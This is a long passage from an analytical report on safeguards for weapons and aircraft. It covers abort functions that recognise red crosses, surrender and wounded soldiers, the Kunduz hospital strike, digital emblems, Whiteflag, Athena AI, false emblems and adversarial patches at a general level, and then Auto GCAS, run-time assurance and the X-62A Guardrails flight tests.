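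They also claim that MinAI is less likely to introduce fatal errors. A maximally-just machine is supposed to ensure that ethically obligatory attacks take place, so a mistake in its reasoning could lead it to attack someone, whereas a mistake by MinAI can only spare someone. This is the same asymmetry between restraining and attacking as before, with the same exception for defensive fire.

Research on gun locks shows that a reasoning safeguard has to know a lot. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes guns that lock when firing would be unethical. In one simulation, the software proved in under a second that it must lock an attacker's rifle. In another, it took three seconds to prove that it must leave a police officer's gun unlocked, because shooting the attacker would save lives. But the researchers had supplied the facts behind the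 proofs, including what each person intended. The two times are therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform in a real car park, where the hard part is finding out what the man with the rifle intends to do. MinAI is simpler because it needs no theory of the operator's intentions.

The comparison with Arkin's governor makes MinAI look better than it should in one respect, though. According to Dennis and Fisher, Arkin's team openly assumed that a machine could tell targets apart accurately despite the fog of war, and their test scenarios provided the necessary information up front. Nobody could test MinAI that way, because recognition is nearly all it does. Leaving out ethical reasoning removes one hard problem, but the weapon still has to solve the hard problem of recognition.

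In 2018, Galliott and Scholz treated machines that reason about open-ended situations as a distant prospect, but current language models can discuss a proportionality case at length. That weakens the claim that nobody could build such a system, although the case for the narrow function still holds. An argument about proportionality, however fluent, is no better than its estimate of how many people are in the farmhouse, and somebody would have to check the reasoning before trusting the system with a veto, let alone an attack.

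### From painted crosses to wounded soldiers

MinAI's list mixes tasks of very different difficulty, as its proponents acknowledge.

Protective emblems are the easiest to recognise because they were designed to be distinctive and come in a few fixed shapes and colours. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) shows a standard detection program, Faster R-CNN, marking red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The program draws one box around a tent and another around a cross. If the second box lies inside the first, a simple rule treats the cross as being on the tent.

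Even protective emblems are easy to miss when they are small. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics. Apart from some small emblems on the medics' vehicle, the two are very hard to tell apart.

Protected buildings are harder to recognise because their use may not be visible from outside. A school can look like an office or a barracks, and most schools carry no emblem. Galliott and Scholz propose loading the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into the weapon. This is effectively a no-strike list, and it has the weakness seen at Minab.

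Civilians are even harder to recognise, because their protection depends on whether they belong to the armed forces or are taking part in the fighting, and no visible feature identifies them. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his sheep, and a fighter may wear jeans. Hinck and colleagues suggest that software should instead recognise combatants and treat everyone else as protected. This fits the legal presumption of civilian status, but the weapon would abort whenever the software failed to recognise a soldier, which could be most of the time in smoke or woodland.

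The same article raises the possibility of fitting every portable weapon in the world with a radio tag and treating anybody without a tag as protected. The lack of a signal would then count as proof that a person is harmless, so a soldier could gain protection by removing the tag from his rifle. The article says the proposal depends on every manufacturer and every army taking part, but armies have no obvious reason to do so.

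Surrendering and wounded soldiers are the hardest to recognise, because they may have become protected only seconds earlier. Surrender is the easier of the two to detect, since a person who surrenders is trying to be understood. Devitt and colleagues illustrate trials by two Australian companies in which a program labelled a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. They propose tracking the change itself next, as when a person holding a gun drops it and raises his hands. Wounded people often give no signal. Hinck and colleagues propose training software on posture and body temperature, using drone footage of soldiers who are hurt, hiding or lying in ambush. But a sniper and an unconscious man may both lie face down and still, even though only the unconscious man is protected.

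Devitt and colleagues publish pictures of successful detections but no error rates, and they describe the images of surrender as highly magnified. A buyer cannot learn from these pictures how often the program misses a white flag or mistakes laundry for one. Tests on ordinary drone footage give some reason for caution. On VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage that researchers use to compare detectors, programs find cars far more reliably than pedestrians, even though the footage shows peacetime streets without smoke or camouflage.

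The ranking matters because the easiest task addresses only a small part of the harm. Devitt and colleagues draw on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. The vast majority resulted from human error, with decision-makers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for fighters. Those findings are the best evidence that a second check could save lives. But most victims of such errors wear no emblem, so a function that recognises only red crosses would help few of them, and recognising civilians is a much harder problem.

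### The Kunduz hospital strike

Emblem recognition ought to help most at hospitals, and the usual example is the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the attack happened on 3 October 2015, during an operation in support of Afghan forces. An AC-130U gunship fired on the building at night for about half an hour. Doctors Without Borders (2016), the charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

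The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and one of its main communications systems failed on the way. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reports that somebody emailed the list to the aircraft in flight, but the list did not arrive and the sender did not check.

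The crew were looking for a building the Taliban had seized. When they plotted its coordinates, the aircraft's system directed them to an open field. They searched nearby and found the hospital, which broadly matched the description troops on the ground had given over the radio. The intended target was about 400 metres away. Throughout the attack, both the crew and the ground commander believed the gunship was firing at the right building.

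A loaded no-strike list would probably have stopped this strike, because the aim point lay on a listed hospital. PBS reports that the military has since required crews to load the data before take-off.

Detecting an emblem would have been harder. Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. A thermal camera shows differences in the heat that surfaces give off. Red and white paint at the same temperature can appear almost the same shade of grey, so at night a large red cross on a roof may be invisible in the image.

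It is doubtful that the Kunduz hospital displayed a red cross or red crescent. Devitt and colleagues write that the hospitals attacked in Kunduz and Yemen displayed a red crescent, but Doctors Without Borders normally marks its hospitals with its own name and logo, and it described its own flags on the roof at Kunduz. A detector trained only on the official emblems would have missed those flags even in daylight. Software that recognised buildings by their shape might have made matters worse, because the hospital resembled the description of the target closely enough to convince the crew.

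The Kunduz strike also exposes a gap in MinAI's design. The gunship fired shells without seekers, so any check would have had to run in the aircraft's fire-control system and block the gun. To identify the target, the crew had only coordinates that led to a field and a description given over the radio. Software can't detect something unexpected unless someone has entered what is expected in a form it can read, and that is least likely to happen in urgent strikes to defend troops. Most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen that Devitt and colleagues discuss were also short-notice strikes of this kind.

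### Emblems that a weapon can read

If sensors cannot detect paint, medical units could use markings that sensors can detect. Additional Protocol I already lets them use emblems that show up in infrared, and they may also use lights, radio signals and radar beacons. A strip of material that reflects heat differently from the roof beneath it would be cheap and need no power supply.

Hinck and colleagues, most of whom work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, propose a much more ambitious system for fixed sites. A hospital would constantly transmit a radar signal containing its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon would pick up the signal, work out its own position by satellite navigation, and check a database to see whether a protected site exists at that place and whether the code is genuine. It would then send a radio query to a tag at the hospital. If the tag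 replied, the weapon would break off the attack and steer clear. The exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before impact, which might also give people time to leave the building.

Each extra check makes the emblem harder to fake but raises the chance that the weapon will miss a real one. Suppose that the radar signal, the database link and the radio tag each work 90 per cent of the time, independently. If the weapon aborts only when all three work, it would do so on about 73 per cent of approaches, and more than a quarter of attacks on real hospitals would go ahead. If one working check were enough, the weapon would abort 99.9 per cent of the time, but a forger would need to fake only one. Jamming makes requiring all three even less reliable, because a single jammer could block several at once. The article suggests bringing in a human when a check fails, which would need another radio link.

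For the codes, the article recommends digital certificates like those browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. A trusted body would issue the certificates and could revoke them after misuse, even for a whole warring party. However, a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a passive radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate.

The scheme works poorly for vehicles and people. An ambulance moves, so a database cannot list a fixed position for it, and a powerful transmitter would reveal the ambulance and the unit it serves from far away. Hinck and colleagues propose short-range tags or visual emblems for such vehicles. Fixed sites also take a risk by broadcasting their location, since attackers have struck medical facilities whose coordinates they had received. An emblem at any frequency will stop a strike only if the weapon's owner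 wants it to.

### Whiteflag and the problem of whom to trust

Whiteflag is an open standard for sending such information as messages instead of beacons. A hospital, an aid convoy or an army can post a message in a set format, for instance to mark a protected building, report a minefield or announce a convoy's route. The messages go on a blockchain, a record copied across many computers so that nobody can quietly alter an old entry. Senders can prove who they are, and they can encrypt a message so that only chosen parties can read it, which is useful for a hospital that trusts only one side in a war.

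Whiteflag's developers tested its software in 2018 on a public test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Devitt and colleagues, one of whom is a Whiteflag developer, place the protocol at level 5 on the nine-point scale engineers use for technical readiness. At that level it worked and its testers found it useful, but it still needed trials in realistic operations.

Messages stored permanently on the blockchain can still be false. An armed group could, for example, mark its headquarters as a clinic. Devitt and colleagues therefore propose a wider network, called PAUSE, that would weigh messages against other information, such as satellite images and reports from people nearby. One method they describe gives less weight to sources with a poor track record and groups similar sources together, so that fifty accounts controlled by one militia would not count as fifty witnesses.

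Hinck and colleagues reject the blockchain for their emblem because somebody would still have to decide who deserves protection and when to withdraw it. Enemies will disagree about those decisions, and coding the rules for reaching agreement is complex and prone to error. The researchers would rather have a neutral body decide, and the International Committee of the Red Cross already looks after the traditional emblem. A neutral body seems the better choice for hospitals. An open ledger would be more useful to people whom no central body has registered, such as a family that wants to report that it is sheltering in a cellar.

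The ledger's slow updates also limit what a weapon could do with it. Bitcoin, one of the networks Whiteflag can use, adds a block only about every ten minutes, which is fast enough for a planner choosing a target but far too slow for a bomb that is already falling.

The American aid agency USAID took up a similar idea. By 2023 it was leading work on the Human Security Information System, a blockchain record of hospitals, aid sites and other civilian places that could feed data directly into military networks such as Link 16. The project lost its sponsor when the Trump administration shut USAID down in 2025.

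### Athena AI

Athena AI, a product of the Australian company of the same name, advises a person, who makes the final decision, and is not built into a weapon. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software checks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of injury or surrender, and alerts the operator when a person or object is protected from attack. The operator can also see the software's confidence level and how likely the blast is to cause damage.

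The project began in 2018 with MinAI as one of its foundations. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios that involved difficult decisions based on limited intelligence. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers then worked out how the law of war might be expressed in code. This produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Each neural network can be traced to its training data, which helps investigators after a mistake.

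The article describes a careful process but gives no accuracy figures to support its claim that Athena AI identifies protected objects "quickly and accurately", so readers cannot tell how well the software recognises a wounded man. It says that testing was still under way, including an independent evaluation of how people perform with the tool. Bornstein works for the company, and Scholz co-wrote this article, the MinAI proposal and the PAUSE paper, so the three are not independent sources of support.

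Unlike an automatic abort, an adviser of this kind may lead an operator who sees three people marked as protected to take the absence of a mark on the fourth as permission to fire. The developers do call for training on when to cross-check the software.

The state of each idea, as its own proponents described it between 2018 and 2024, was roughly this:

| Idea | What existed | What remained a proposal |
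|---|---|---|
| MinAI | Programs that found emblems and gestures of surrender in sample video | A weapon that aborts when it finds them |
| Cross-frequency emblem | Beacons, radio tags and certificates, all in use for other purposes | The combined system, with no reported tests |
| Whiteflag | A working protocol, tested on a trial network | Use in a war, and any link to a weapon |
| Athena AI | Software that alerts an operator, with evaluation under way | An automatic block based on its output |

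### False emblems

If weapons abort strikes on anything marked with a red cross, an enemy has a reason to paint the emblem on military targets. Galliott and Scholz reply first that this would be perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids. Strictly, Article 37 covers feigning protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Painting a cross on a depot only to save it falls more clearly under Article 38, which bans improper use of the emblem. The act is unlawful either way, but that alone is a weak answer to the objection, as Galliott and Scholz accept when they say that many fighters ignore the law.

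Their better replies are that staff can check a suspicious emblem with the Red Cross and, if they find it is being misused, list it as expected so that the next weapon ignores it. A misused emblem on a building would then delay an attack rather than prevent it permanently.

The delay can still do serious harm. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 orders, the enemy puts convincing false emblems on a fifth of the lawful targets. False blocks rise from 495 to 2,376, and the safeguard is then worth having only if a wrongful attack does at least about 26 times the harm of a false block, up from 5.5. The enemy will presumably start with the targets it most wants to keep. If staff expose most of the fakes after one failed strike, that ratio falls, but a tank with a painted cross has to be exposed again each time it moves to a new place.

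For the tank, Devitt and colleagues suggest that the software should look at more than the cross. A cross on something shaped like a tank is contradictory evidence, and the absence of any registered medical vehicle in the area would add to the suspicion. This would catch crude fakes, but real armoured ambulances often share a hull with fighting vehicles, as in the photograph of the two British vehicles. A rule that discounts crosses on armour would take protection away from the medics who drive them. Registration would separate real ambulances from fakes better than shape, provided it reached the weapon.

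Hinck and colleagues, who favour a stronger emblem, acknowledge that it would also be more tempting to abuse. Their emblem could halt an attack without any human involvement, whereas a traditional one relies on people to show restraint. Even a pause for human review could give the defenders time to shoot the weapon down. The abuse would also be harder to expose, because nobody can photograph a radio signal, and a drone with a poor data link may turn away without its operator ever learning why. MinAI's log helps only if the weapon transmits it before destroying itself. Without that record, commanders would see unexplained failures and might switch the function off, which would leave real hospitals as exposed as before.

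Galliott and Scholz are least convincing on attacks against the seeker. They argue that an enemy who jams or damages it in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the safeguard was not needed anyway. That holds if the jammer and the target are the same thing, but not for a clinic next to a jammer, or for the ambulance in the farmyard while a rocket crew across the road fills the air with smoke.

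### Altered images

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also make a neural network mislabel it, even when the image looks normal to a person. An attacker could use such changes to hide a real emblem from the software or make it detect an emblem that no human would notice.

When Galliott and Scholz wrote, the leading example of fooling a neural network was a set of stop signs with markings that imitated wear and tear. The network classified every one as a speed-limit sign. In reply, they cited another team, which found that the same signs did not fool a detector. The first experiment had used a classifier, which labels an image already cropped around the sign, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, from changing distances and angles. Galliott and Scholz concluded that a universal trick against detectors was hard to imagine, though they called for more research.

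Later research contradicted their main point by showing that detectors are not inherently safe. Other teams soon designed printed signs and patches that fooled detectors, including Faster R-CNN, the program in the red-cross demonstration. Some of these attacks worked even when filmed from a moving car. Researchers have since used printed patterns to hide people from detectors, and have also disguised vehicles in aerial images.

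The attacks are not reliable either. A team at the University of California, Irvine, reported in 2025 that published attacks on sign recognition worked every time against certain functions in commercial cars but did much worse overall. One likely reason was that the cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it, so an attacker had to hide it from every angle on the approach.

A weapon could use the same method, but with a trade-off. Suppose its software takes ten looks at the target, and an altered pattern hides a real emblem in 80 per cent of them. If a single detection is enough to abort, the weapon still spares the hospital about 89 per cent of the time. But if the software also detects an emblem that isn't there in 1 per cent of looks, the same rule aborts nearly 10 per cent of sound attacks. Requiring five detections out of ten almost eliminates those false aborts but cuts the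 chance of sparing the hospital to about 3 per cent. These figures treat each look as independent, which is optimistic, since the same smoke or pattern may spoil all ten. They also show that no setting defends against both kinds of deception, because requiring fewer detections makes it harder to hide a real emblem but easier to trigger an abort with a fake one.

False emblems are a likelier threat than hidden real ones, because every commander has something to protect from attack. Few fighters gain from hiding a real red cross, except a force that wants its enemy to bomb a hospital and take the blame. If the emblem is successfully hidden, the attack goes ahead as it would have without MinAI, so the hospital is worse off only if the crew checked less carefully because they trusted the software.

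Galliott and Scholz want the code and the training images to be public, so that researchers everywhere can attack and strengthen the system and poorer countries can use it. Open testing has worked well in cryptography, where a published cipher stays secure because each user keeps a secret key. A recognition program has no such key, so an enemy could try patterns against his own copy until one worked and then paint it on his depots. Keeping the program secret also gives limited protection, because patterns designed against one program sometimes fool another. A sensible compromise might be to publish the test images and the error rates while each force trains its own version. Outsiders could then see how often the safeguard fails, and an enemy would at least have to guess which pattern defeats it.

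## Taking control briefly to prevent a collision

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot for a few seconds to avoid hitting the ground and then returns it. This is easier to automate than recognition because it depends mainly on the jet's position, its speed and a map of the ground, whereas recognition software has to handle smoke, disguise and scenes its makers never photographed. Auto GCAS does not affect whom the pilot attacks, but its designers had to settle questions that any safeguard raises, such as how often it may intervene wrongly and whether the pilot can switch it off.

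### How Auto GCAS works

Many fighter pilots die by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can press a pilot into the seat with eight or nine times the force of gravity, which drains blood from the brain and can cause a blackout within seconds. Other pilots lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until they are too low to pull out. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

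Auto GCAS repeats a short cycle throughout the flight:

1. Navigation equipment supplies the jet's position, height and motion.
2. A computer predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
3. The computer compares that path, with a safety buffer, against a digital terrain map stored on board.
4. If the recovery would no longer clear the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
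5. Once the jet is on course to clear the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

In the second step, the computer tests whether a recovery would still work, and recovery can still be easy even in a steep dive. Pilots dive at the ground on purpose when they bomb or strafe, so a system that reacted to every descent would be useless in combat.

The F-16 version always performs the same manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons for not calculating the best escape each time: engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres, since a heavy transport may have to turn away from a ridge it can't climb over.

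### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out:

- *Do no harm.* The system must not make the jet uncontrollable, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, or otherwise put them in danger.
- *Do not interfere.* It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
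- *Prevent collisions.* It must steer the jet away from the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list more detailed rules under each heading. To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too far above the direction of travel for the wings to work properly. It must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landing. Pilots can turn it off or, for low flying, choose a setting with smaller buffers and less protection.

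Prevention comes last partly because an unnecessary pull-up can itself kill people, for instance when another jet is flying a few metres above. A fault in the navigation equipment could be worse. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a system that rolls the jet upside down and pulls it into the ground because its data about which way is up are wrong. The first requirement is meant to stop the safeguard from causing such crashes.

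Collisions with the ground are also rare, so even infrequent mistakes by the system can outnumber real recoveries. Suppose a fleet of 600 fighters flies 200 hours per aircraft each year, and one jet a year would hit the ground without the system. If the system pulled up by mistake once every 10,000 flying hours, it would make twelve false recoveries for every real one. Pilots would have good reason to switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough.

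Engineers therefore needed a definition of "too early". In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers measured how much time was left when each recovery began, where zero meant that the jet would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left.

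That leaves a narrow window. At 400 knots a jet covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the predicted path, the terrain map and the buffers must all be accurate enough to fit inside that distance. The narrow window also means that the system intervenes only after an alert pilot would have acted, so it seldom has to overrule one.

### Tests and service record

According to Shapiro, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 the Air Force asked Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, to review it. He found that the analysis counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours, so it couldn't be used to compare risks. Once he had the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical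 failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

The main test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a recorded failure. That is strong evidence that the recovery works when it should, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. After the system had entered the fleet, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test squadron was still testing fixes for issues found in the field.

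The best-known rescue happened over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot blacked out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he was still unconscious. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the company that helped develop the system, adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The instructor did not know whether the student or Auto GCAS had saved the aircraft until after seeing the cockpit video.

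Counting a save means judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the intervention. There is little doubt in the Arizona case, because the jet was seconds from impact. But some pilots wake in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in an F-16 without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated calls woke him. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, so its saves are less doubtful than those of a system that intervened early.

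The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* has the latest official count, crediting the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin claims 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave those figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Neither organisation explains the one-incident difference. Both counts exceed an earlier Air Force forecast that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The Air Force has also put the system on the F-35, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades for the F-16.

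Neither the Air Force Research Laboratory nor the manufacturer lists a crash that a working Auto GCAS failed to prevent, though neither has much reason to publicize one. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, which implies that it expects a few failures. If flying into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent at most about 73 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths.

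Most of the remaining deaths and losses have causes that a pull-up cannot remedy. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) describes an F-16 that crashed in a field after partly losing power. Such a fault can also disable the equipment a safeguard needs. When a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, commentators pointed out that it did not yet have Auto GCAS, because its older analogue flight controls had delayed installation. A former F-16 instructor replied in the NOWnews report that the system might not have helped, since it takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

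### Monitor, backup controller and switch

*Run-time assurance* mechanisms check commands while a machine is operating and change those that would break a safety limit. Auto GCAS is one example. Others keep drones out of forbidden airspace or stop robots from hitting each other.

The simplest form, the *Simplex architecture*, adds three parts to whatever normally controls the machine. A *monitor* checks whether the machine is about to cross a safety limit. A *backup controller* continuously works out a command that would keep it safe. A *switch* passes on the normal command until the monitor detects danger, then passes on the backup command. In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the normal controller, and the backup command is the roll and pull-up.

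This arrangement appeals to engineers because they do not have to prove that the normal controller is safe, which is impossible for a pilot and has no good method for a large neural network. They can concentrate on the monitor, the backup and the switch, which are usually much simpler, and they don't have to repeat the work when somebody updates the normal controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the normal controller. A bad one would keep triggering the backup, and the machine would never finish its job.

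The switch also needs a rule for giving control back to the pilot. If it gives control back the moment the danger passes, an unconscious pilot's hand on the stick may push the jet straight back toward the limit, and control can switch repeatedly between the pilot and the system. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing the recovery until the jet is on a path clear of the ground.

Some systems have further monitors. One checks for sensor data that are missing, stale or outside any reasonable range, and prevents the backup from acting on them. Another blocks the backup when taking control would be dangerous for some other reason, such as when a jet is connected to a tanker.

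Two safeguards on one machine can conflict. For example, a jet may be about to hit a hill while flying close to a no-fly zone. If separate systems handle the two dangers, the switch may deal with the hill first and send the jet into the zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, a single integrated system that can look for an escape that avoids both. The Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System uses this approach to avoid the ground and other aircraft. An integrated system can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to develop, while separate modules are easier to verify one at a time.

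### Constraint sets and safe sets

A monitor that acted only at the limit would act too late. Run-time assurance therefore distinguishes two sets of states, where a state includes speed as well as position.

The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit. The *safe set* contains the states from which the machine can keep obeying the limits indefinitely, given what its controls can do. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but no driver could stop it in time, so it is outside the safe set.

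For a car heading straight at a wall, the boundary of the safe set is easy to calculate. A car moving at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 400/10, or 40 metres. The system must therefore brake by the time the car is 40 metres away. If the wall is at distance *d*, the safety margin is

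*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*),

and the car is in the safe set whenever *h* is zero or more.

Small errors in the model can use up that margin. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres first, so the system has to act at 50 metres. If the road is damp and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a system that waits until 40 metres will let it hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. The proof is still valid in both cases, but it assumes better braking than the car has. Engineers add buffers to allow for such errors, and each buffer makes the system intervene earlier.

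An aircraft is harder to protect because it can't stop in the air, so its recovery has to end in something it can keep doing, such as flying level or circling. There is usually no short formula for the boundary of its safe set, so the computer simulates the recovery from the jet's present state and checks that it stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. Auto GCAS works this way. The method works for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but small errors in the data affect the result more as the simulated recovery gets longer.

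### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch does nothing until the system reaches the boundary, then takes over completely. In a car, it would not brake at 41 metres but would brake fully at 40. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler response. It combines a measure of safety margin, like *h* above, with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink. The limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all.

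Suppose the rule is that the margin may shrink each second at a rate of no more than half its present size. At 20 metres per second, the limits on the driver are these:

| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | What the driver may do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Hold speed, but not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

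Holding speed reduces the margin by 20 metres a second. The rule permits this at 80 metres from the wall, because the margin there is 40 metres and the rule lets it shrink by up to half its value per second. Under full braking the margin stays constant, since the stopping distance falls as fast as the distance to the wall. If the driver's command satisfies the rule, the system does not change it; otherwise, the system substitutes the nearest command that does. The result is smoother than a switch, but the system begins to restrict the driver 40 metres sooner.

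### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method called Guardrails on a full-sized jet. Standard control barrier functions require the computer to work out how a small change in the jet's present state would alter the whole simulated recovery. This takes a lot of computation for an aircraft, whose model here has eight variables. Guardrails avoids the calculation by mixing the pilot's command with the backup command.

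The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, to whichever side is shorter. Turning round keeps the jet from crossing a boundary ahead, and staying level keeps it between a floor and a ceiling. The computer simulates this turn from the present state and finds the smallest margin along the way. It then sets a blending parameter, λ, between 0 and 1:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

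Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises as the margin shrinks and reaches 1 at zero margin, where the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second toward the boundary and the backup commands 10 degrees a second away from it. With λ at 0.5, the combined command is a roll of 15 degrees a second toward the boundary. At 0.8, the two commands cancel out, and above that the jet rolls away.

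The trials took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024, with the Air Force Test Pilot School. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 built for testing flight software. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, pilots tried to break limits on g-force, height and position, separately and in combination. In one test, Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. The value of λ stayed below 1, so the pilot never lost all control. In another, the jet turned to fly alongside a geofence and stayed there for about 25 seconds while the pilot kept trying to roll into the forbidden area.

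Singletary and colleagues report success in every test, but in some tests the jet exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails restricted the command, but the aircraft's response lagged behind the command and overshot it. They suggest a larger buffer or a better model of the controls. Their model treats the jet as a point, leaves out wind, and does not control airspeed, which fell rapidly in some tests. They acknowledge that the safety guarantee depends on how well the model matches the aircraft.

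They also found that Guardrails began acting well before the jet reached the floor, and that the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. The team chose not to raise λ more sharply near the floor, which would reduce the bobbing but take more control from the pilot.

These tests show that the method works on a real fighter, but they tested it much less severely than a decade of service has tested Auto GCAS. The floor was an imaginary line thousands of feet above the desert, so crossing it would have done no damage. A human flew all of the tests, although the article presents Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, so an independent trial would be valuable.

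### Why this success transfers only in part

Some of these techniques apply directly to weapons. If somebody supplies the coordinates of a hospital, software can keep an armed drone outside a boundary around it, much as Guardrails kept the X-62A behind its geofence. A separate monitor, a check for failed sensors and a tested backup are sensible in almost any safeguard. Blending is useful for steering but not for firing, because a missile is either launched or not.

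The order of the Auto GCAS requirements is harder to apply to a safeguard that recognises civilians. A pilot who accepts some missed recoveries in return for fewer false ones is mostly trading one risk to himself against another. With the civilian safeguard, false blocks put the crew at risk, while missed blocks put civilians at risk. A military that ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent" would be accepting more missed blocks on behalf of civilians, who cannot turn the safeguard off.

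Designers also get better feedback from aircraft crashes than from weapon strikes. Crash investigators have wreckage and flight data, and can usually tell whether the safeguard acted. After a bomb hits a house, the attacker may never learn who was inside, so an absence of recorded errors may only mean that nobody looked. An enemy may also disguise a target to fool a weapon's safeguard, which is not a problem with terrain.

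Auto GCAS also has a known escape manoeuvre. Pulling up leads into open sky on nearly every flight, and engineers can test it in advance. A weapon's nearest equivalent is to hold fire or steer toward ground believed to be empty, but that ground may be occupied, and holding fire against an incoming missile can be fatal.

The biggest difference is in what the safeguard has to determine. Instruments measure height above the ground with an error that engineers can estimate, and a buffer of a few dozen metres may cover most of that error. No instrument measures whether a man has surrendered or a van is serving as an ambulance, so software has to infer it from appearance. If the software labels an ambulance as a supply truck, a buffer can't absorb the mistake, even if the software has located the vehicle precisely.

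A designer could use the program's confidence score as the margin *h*. But no equations predict how the score will change when smoke drifts across the road or the van turns side-on, as the equations of flight do for a jet's height over the next few seconds. Even if the score could be predicted perfectly, the proof would apply only to the score. It could guarantee that the weapon avoids every vehicle the software labels as an ambulance, but the weapon would still be allowed to attack a real ambulance that the software had mislabeled.

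## Stopping a weapon after launch

Unlike a jet that pulls out of a dive, a bomb or missile in flight cannot fly home and land, so whoever designs an abort function must decide where the weapon will come down and whether it will explode there.

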